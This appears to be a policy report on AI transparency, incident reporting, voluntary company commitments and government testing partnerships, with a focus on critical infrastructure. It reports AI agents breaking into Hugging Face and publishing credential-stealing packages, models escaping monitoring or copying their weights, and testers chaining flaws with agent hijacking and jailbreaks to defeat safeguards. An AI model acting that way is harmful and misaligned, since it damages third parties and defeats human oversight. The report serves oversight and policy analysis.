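| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
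| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### How much do readers learn?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. These cover a model's training data, basic design, risks and effects after release. The researchers ask each company for a report, and if it declines, they look for the information themselves.

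Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave thirteen companies an average of 41 points in its December 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Microsoft wasn't among the thirteen. OpenAI, Google and Amazon earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and components.

The fall in the average exaggerates the change, because the researchers made several indicators harder and replaced others. A clearer sign of declining cooperation is that only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company values it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that large companies avoid the lowest ranks but have little incentive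 to lead. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored above average, though more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

Companies earn points on the index for disclosing a risk, whether or not they have reduced it, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. To judge its safety, someone has to examine the evidence behind the disclosure.

METR has done this several times with Anthropic, which publishes unusually long risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. Much of that criticism was possible from outside the company only because Anthropic had published its argument.

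The August report had a public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have agreed that the risk was low because they overestimated the monitoring. That matters because Anthropic will have to rely more on its monitoring as its models' abilities grow.

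Their review was fairly brief, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but did neither. For a second review, published in November, METR saw a private version of the report and much other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

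This time, Anthropic's redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, according to a METR statement quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much of the redaction the safety concern justifies.

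Few organisations can do this kind of review. The pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* included four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite raising money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A law requiring outside reviews of every large developer would need to allow time to train more reviewers.

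### A public register of high-risk systems

Microsoft supported a national register that would show where each high-risk AI system was in use and what protected the public from it. Its example was Amsterdam's register, which explains in plain language each algorithm the city uses. The United States still has no such register. Federal agencies publish lists of their own AI uses, with more than 1,700 for 2024, but these don't cover AI used by privately owned power companies or town waterworks.

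The EU is building a public database of high-risk AI systems, but it will omit most of those this report covers. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure is registered nationally instead, and countries don't have to publish those entries. Residents may therefore be unable to look up the software that protects their water supply, even if they can look up software that sorts job applications.

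If fifty waterworks used the same chlorine controller, a public list of them would give an attacker who found one flaw fifty targets. But residents can ask their utility whether it has a working safety brake without knowing the controller's make and version. A register could publish the utility's name, what its AI controls in general terms, whether the AI can act without approval, and when staff last practised running the plant without it. The supplier, software version and network details would go only to the regulator and CISA. American law has let infrastructure owners give the federal government security information in confidence since 2002, so this confidential reporting would need little new law.

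The public part of the register would still reveal something to attackers, particularly if a utility had to disclose that it had never tested its brake. The regulator could give the utility a few months to run a test before publishing the entry. The register would also need a better definition than the one in California's survey of state bodies, or it might be as empty as that survey.

### Which incidents must companies report?

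Microsoft's transparency chapter has no general proposal for reporting AI incidents. In July 2025, only China and the EU required such reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The EU's AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The European Commission prepared guidance on Article 73 for a start in August 2026, but the high-risk rules were later delayed, so the duty can have little effect on infrastructure before December 2027. Suppliers will then generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure.

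Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, which creates a gap that the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as medical devices. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but didn't adapt the definition to them.

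On a literal reading of the EU rules, OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody died, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and there was no known breach of fundamental rights serious enough to require a report. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which in this context seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any of Hugging Face's computers.

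The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that cover serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice has similar wording, but neither document binds the courts. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, because it mainly applies to models on the EU market. The model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face wasn't meant for release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved.

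OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. A company can also use that uncertainty as an excuse to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

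The word "irreversible" could also keep some infrastructure failures from being reported. If an AI controller caused a blackout like Spain's, which engineers reversed within a day, its supplier might argue that the disruption was reversible. A death would make the incident reportable anyway, but regulators should be told when an AI cuts off a country's electricity even if nobody dies.

California's definition is even narrower. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An AI agent could stop a town's water pumps for a day without meeting any of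 these tests.

Newsom has ordered state officials to recommend a better definition. The Institute for Law & AI suggests listing events that a developer can observe, including a model escaping its controls, an autonomous cyberattack or a disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, since a capable new model may take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It also wants developers to report near misses, and the state to have the power to investigate and warn other companies with the same weakness.

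The warnings would help infrastructure most, because many utilities may use the same flawed product. SB 53 now lets officials pass incident reports to certain parts of government, but not to other developers. The public will get one anonymised summary a year, starting in January 2027.

Companies will report more near misses if a report doesn't automatically lead to punishment. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty for it. AI developers could get similar protection for incidents they report on time, but it would not cover reckless conduct or excuse them from compensation they owe for harm.

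### Labels on AI-made content

Besides supporting a law on labels, Microsoft promised to mark images from its own Bing Image Creator and Designer. It uses Content Credentials, a technical standard it helped develop, to attach a signed record of a file's origin.

On 2 August 2026, California and the EU began requiring companies to mark AI-generated content. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool for detecting their own output. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. In the EU, providers must use machine-readable marks, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Generators already on the EU market had until 2 December to add the marks.

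The marks are easy to lose. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. California will require large platforms to show this information from January 2027, which should help with honest users' files but will do little against a criminal who runs an open model that adds no mark. A control-room operator who gets a call in the manager's voice asking them to switch off a safety system should call the manager back on a known number.

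### Computing power for researchers

In January 2023 a federal task force recommended that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing pool that Microsoft backed.

The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, using existing budgets and company donations. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud computing credits, and Nvidia $30 million in computing and software. By September 2025, according to the foundation, the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams. The foundation was then offering up to $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. Versions of the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the resource in law, have been before Congress since 2023.

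The pilot is useful, but it can't give universities as much computing power as frontier developers have. At $2 an hour for each chip, the $20 million in credits that Microsoft donated would pay for about a seventh of one training run of 10^26 operations, and hundreds of teams must share the pilot's resources. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power, so safety researchers could do a lot with a modest budget if developers gave them proper access. But researchers who depend on Microsoft's credits may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company.

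California planned its own public computing system, CalCompute, in SB 53. A 14-member group of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would design it and report by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only once the legislature provides money. New York started earlier with Empire AI, a shared computing centre for its universities, which had about $400 million in public and private commitments when the state announced it in 2024.

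### Protecting people who test models

Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in a model often have to break the developer's terms of service, for example by trying to get past the model's safeguards, and the developer can then close their accounts. Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, a film artist, while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

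In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test AI systems. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing those who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing the researchers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities or the National AI Research Resource vouch for them. More than 300 people signed a letter in support.

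Existing law protects only part of this work. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for researchers who get around AI safeguards. It reasoned that the researchers' main problem was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

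Companies worry that criminals could pose as researchers. When someone asks a model for help with a cyberattack, the developer can't easily tell which they are. Having an outside body approve researchers in advance would mostly solve this, but it could exclude people like Southen, who aren't affiliated with a university. Being able to appeal a ban would help them, as long as someone outside the company decided the appeal.

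For infrastructure, protection should cover researchers' tests on a copy of the system, not on the live plant. For example, a researcher testing whether a chlorine controller resists false readings should not send them to a working pump. Suppliers could give approved testers a simulated version, and the testers would report any flaw privately and give utilities time to fix it before publishing.

Employees may see problems that outsiders cannot. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower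 law.

### What should stay secret?

Microsoft accepted in 2023 that openness and security sometimes conflict, and cited model weights as the clearest case for secrecy. Once someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies.

Publishing a model's weights helps research because outsiders can examine how the model works inside, repeat one another's experiments and keep using the same version after the developer has moved to a newer one. But it doesn't make a company open in other ways. The five open-weight developers in the transparency index scored higher on average than the eight others, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. Researchers who had the weights still knew little about the data used to train them.

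Approved researchers could do most of their testing on a model with dangerous abilities without taking a copy. Many tests need only an ordinary account. Other tests, such as removing the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, could take place on the developer's computers or in a government laboratory. This arrangement is slower, and the developer could obstruct a critic, so researchers would need a right to say publicly what access the developer had refused.

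METR already has a version of that right. In its November review, it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. SB 53 similarly requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions as far as security allows. The developer must also keep the full text for five years, but doesn't have to send it to the state. California should ask for it, because an official who can read the redacted material can judge whether it would help an attacker or only embarrass the company.

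## What have partnerships between government and AI companies achieved?

Government testing of AI models has achieved the most. American and British testers have found specific weaknesses in leading products, and developers have fixed some of them within a day. Companies have a mixed record of keeping their safety promises. A federal advisory board on AI in infrastructure lasted nine months. Most exchanges of warnings about attacks are too secret or too new for outsiders to judge.

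Most of the partnerships that governments have announced since 2023 deal with the safety and security of AI itself. The fifth point of Microsoft's blueprint was instead about using AI for public purposes, through partnerships to protect democracy, teach people AI skills and advance environmental sustainability. One later example of this kind is a February 2024 agreement in which Microsoft and 19 other technology companies promised to counter deceptive AI-made content in that year's elections. It is hard to tell how much the agreement helped, because nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without it.

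### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, according to Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, and study AI's risks to society. They also promised to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, which resembles Microsoft's fifth point.

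*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled their disagreements with colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while Apple scored 13%.

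The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% matches its figures for individual companies.) Eleven companies published no evidence that met any of the three tests for this promise. Some of them may protect their weights well but say little about it, since describing a defence can help an attacker. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three tests, so a company can evidently publish some evidence without revealing too much.

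Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because half of them made no image, video or audio generators and so had nothing to mark. All 16 earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

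Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the promises had changed the companies' behavior. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies, and much of the wording of the promises was vague. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their safety teams, without explaining what that would require. A better agreement would have required each company to report after six months on what it had changed, as the researchers recommend.

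### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the text. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but Microsoft didn't sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

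Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company promised. Staff would monitor models for dangerous abilities and make sure the models don't break into other systems. A separate internal team would check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again, and an independent committee of the board would make sure the company fixed any problems.

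The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

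| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks that companies keep their promises | Nobody | An auditor that each company chooses |
| Publication | Reports on new models | Audit results can stay private |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord, which Trump told reporters was morally binding, is an improvement because anyone can find out in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The quality of the audit will be much harder to judge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, and Business Today's *Trump's AI push* adds that they may keep the findings private. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor on 30 December, write undemanding standards in January and still meet every deadline.

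### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

A company can also take back a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its safety policy had committed it since September 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It dropped the promise to pause alone, arguing that a pause could leave the world no safer if less careful competitors carried on.

In May 2024, Anthropic and 15 other companies signed an agreement organised by the British and South Korean governments. They promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. Each company set its own limits, and neither government could penalise a company for changing them. Anthropic had already made a similar promise, but only to the public.

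A promise to pause is easy for a company to keep while its models are fairly harmless. When a model is both dangerous and valuable, the public needs the promise most, and the company has the strongest reason to break it. The accord will face a similar test if an auditor ever tells a company to hold back a profitable model.

Anthropic's reasoning isn't absurd, but it is an argument for a rule that binds all developers, which Amodei now supports. The new policy did have one benefit. Anthropic committed itself to regular risk reports, which METR has been able to examine and criticise, so the public now has more information about the risks. But the policy also dropped the company's commitment to stop if those risks became too great.

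### What government testers have found

The American testing centre, CAISI, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated them to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

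The best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and computers on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in the product in July 2025. The testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

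Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent the summer of 2025 attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that detect misuse. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its product, enforcement and monitors in response. By the end, a successful attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

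Most of these details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the research led to concrete improvements but doesn't quantify them. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers needed non-public tools and details of the safeguards. This is the best argument for partnership, because an outsider with an ordinary account would have found fewer flaws and taken longer, and neither American nor British law gives testers a right to such material.

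The industry as a whole has made uneven progress. In every system they tested, AI Security Institute testers have found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly.

In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the group found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the group broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the cost of an attack differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest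 models. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with CAISI longest. The testing may have helped, or the two companies may already have been investing more in safeguards.

Water utilities benefit only indirectly from these partnerships, because the testers mostly examine whether a model could help an attacker rather than whether it could safely run a pump.

### Who controls the access?

Access that a company grants voluntarily can disappear without explanation. In September 2026, AISI didn't get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official defended the request as standing policy for American companies' new models. AISI had tested another OpenAI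 model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, so the partnership hadn't ended, but the British government couldn't rely on it.

The American arrangement is based on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

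In practice, companies may not feel free to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos. A developer that remembers this will think hard before refusing a White House request. A voluntary scheme lacks limits on officials as well as on companies, because no statute defines what the government may ask for or lets anyone appeal.

Outsiders can't judge how the scheme works, either. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump on 9 September to release it. The signers accepted that some parts might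 have to stay secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could favour those companies and lead to regulatory capture. The warning is persuasive because small developers can't prepare for a process they aren't allowed to read about.

The testing centre is weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director lasted days in April, his successor left after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff now informally report to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. This autumn, the government renamed it the Center for Advancing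 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

With so few resources, the centre depends on the industry it tests. It developed a 600-question chemistry test with Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. The test seems useful. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use. But a test of Meta's models should not depend on a company that Meta partly owns, and a larger budget would let the centre write more of its own tests.

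### The Homeland Security board

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for a board to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure. The department named 22 members in April 2024. Ten ran technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The others included the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, civil rights leaders, academics and the governor of Maryland. None ran a power or water company, though one was the mayor of Seattle, which owns both kinds of utility.

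The board's main contribution was advising the department on its voluntary framework of November 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, and the board stopped work. The board had not existed long enough to show whether infrastructure operators would follow its advice.

The same decision dismissed the members of a more useful body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, who also came from government and industry. At the time, they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. In 2024 the board had investigated how Chinese hackers stole American officials' email from Microsoft's cloud service, and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. Partners from industry can evidently produce blunt findings when they have a particular failure to investigate. A future AI board should also investigate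 particular failures, and its members should include people who run waterworks and power grids. It should be established by statute so that a new administration can't quickly close it.

### Sharing warnings about attacks

AI companies can see some attacks before the victims do. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It closed the hackers' accounts, warned the organisations affected and informed the authorities. The victims' security staff could have spotted the break-ins, but only Anthropic could see the instructions the hackers had given Claude.

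Developers also warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum soon after the 2023 commitments, partly to share information with governments and one another, as Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* recounts. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share details of threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities. They publish little about what they exchange, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the sharing has prevented. The agreement also can't help much when the victim is another kind of organisation. For example, OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

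The federal government's newest effort is a clearinghouse for software flaws, which Trump ordered in June. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA were to form it within 30 days, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. They would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which ones are real, and decide which need fixing first. This should prevent several teams from probing the same equipment at once and keep operators from being overwhelmed by unconfirmed reports. The government doesn't seem to have published figures on how many flaws the clearinghouse has found or how many operators have fixed them.

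Finding software flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. A waterworks may have to stop its pumps to update a controller, and a small one may have nobody who knows how to do it. Trump's order also told CISA to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. For a small utility, a visit from a technician to install updates might help more than access to a model. The clearinghouse also has to guard its list of unfixed flaws, which would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

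Companies share information more freely when doing so doesn't expose them to lawsuits, so even a good partnership can fail if their legal protection lapses. A 2015 law gives them some protection when they share information about cyber threats, but Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025 and restored it only temporarily in mid-November.

### Would a legal right of access work better?

Senators disagree about whether testing should stay voluntary. Mark Warner, a Democrat, wants the National Security Agency to lead evaluations in voluntary partnership with developers. King & Spalding reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he "would go farther" than Trump's June order and make reporting and monitoring mandatory.

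The government can do some testing without anyone's permission. In spring 2026, Government Accountability Office investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, asking two of them for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four activated safeguards, such as refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The investigators judged the resulting plans largely viable. An amateur might not have done as well, because the investigators also drew on their own expertise and other sources. The office ran too few trials to compare the companies.

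These tests didn't depend on a company's goodwill, and the companies had no chance to prepare for them. But the investigators had only a customer's access, so they couldn't examine an unreleased model or read a monitor's reasoning, as AISI's testers had done at OpenAI.

A law could require developers to provide that deeper access, but it couldn't easily make their engineers helpful. AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week while they worked on the biological safeguards, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems for the tests. A company that resented an inspection could supply exactly what the law required and explain none of it. Congress could require access but let testers and engineers agree on the details. A company's cooperation would then affect how quickly the testers worked, but not whether they could start.
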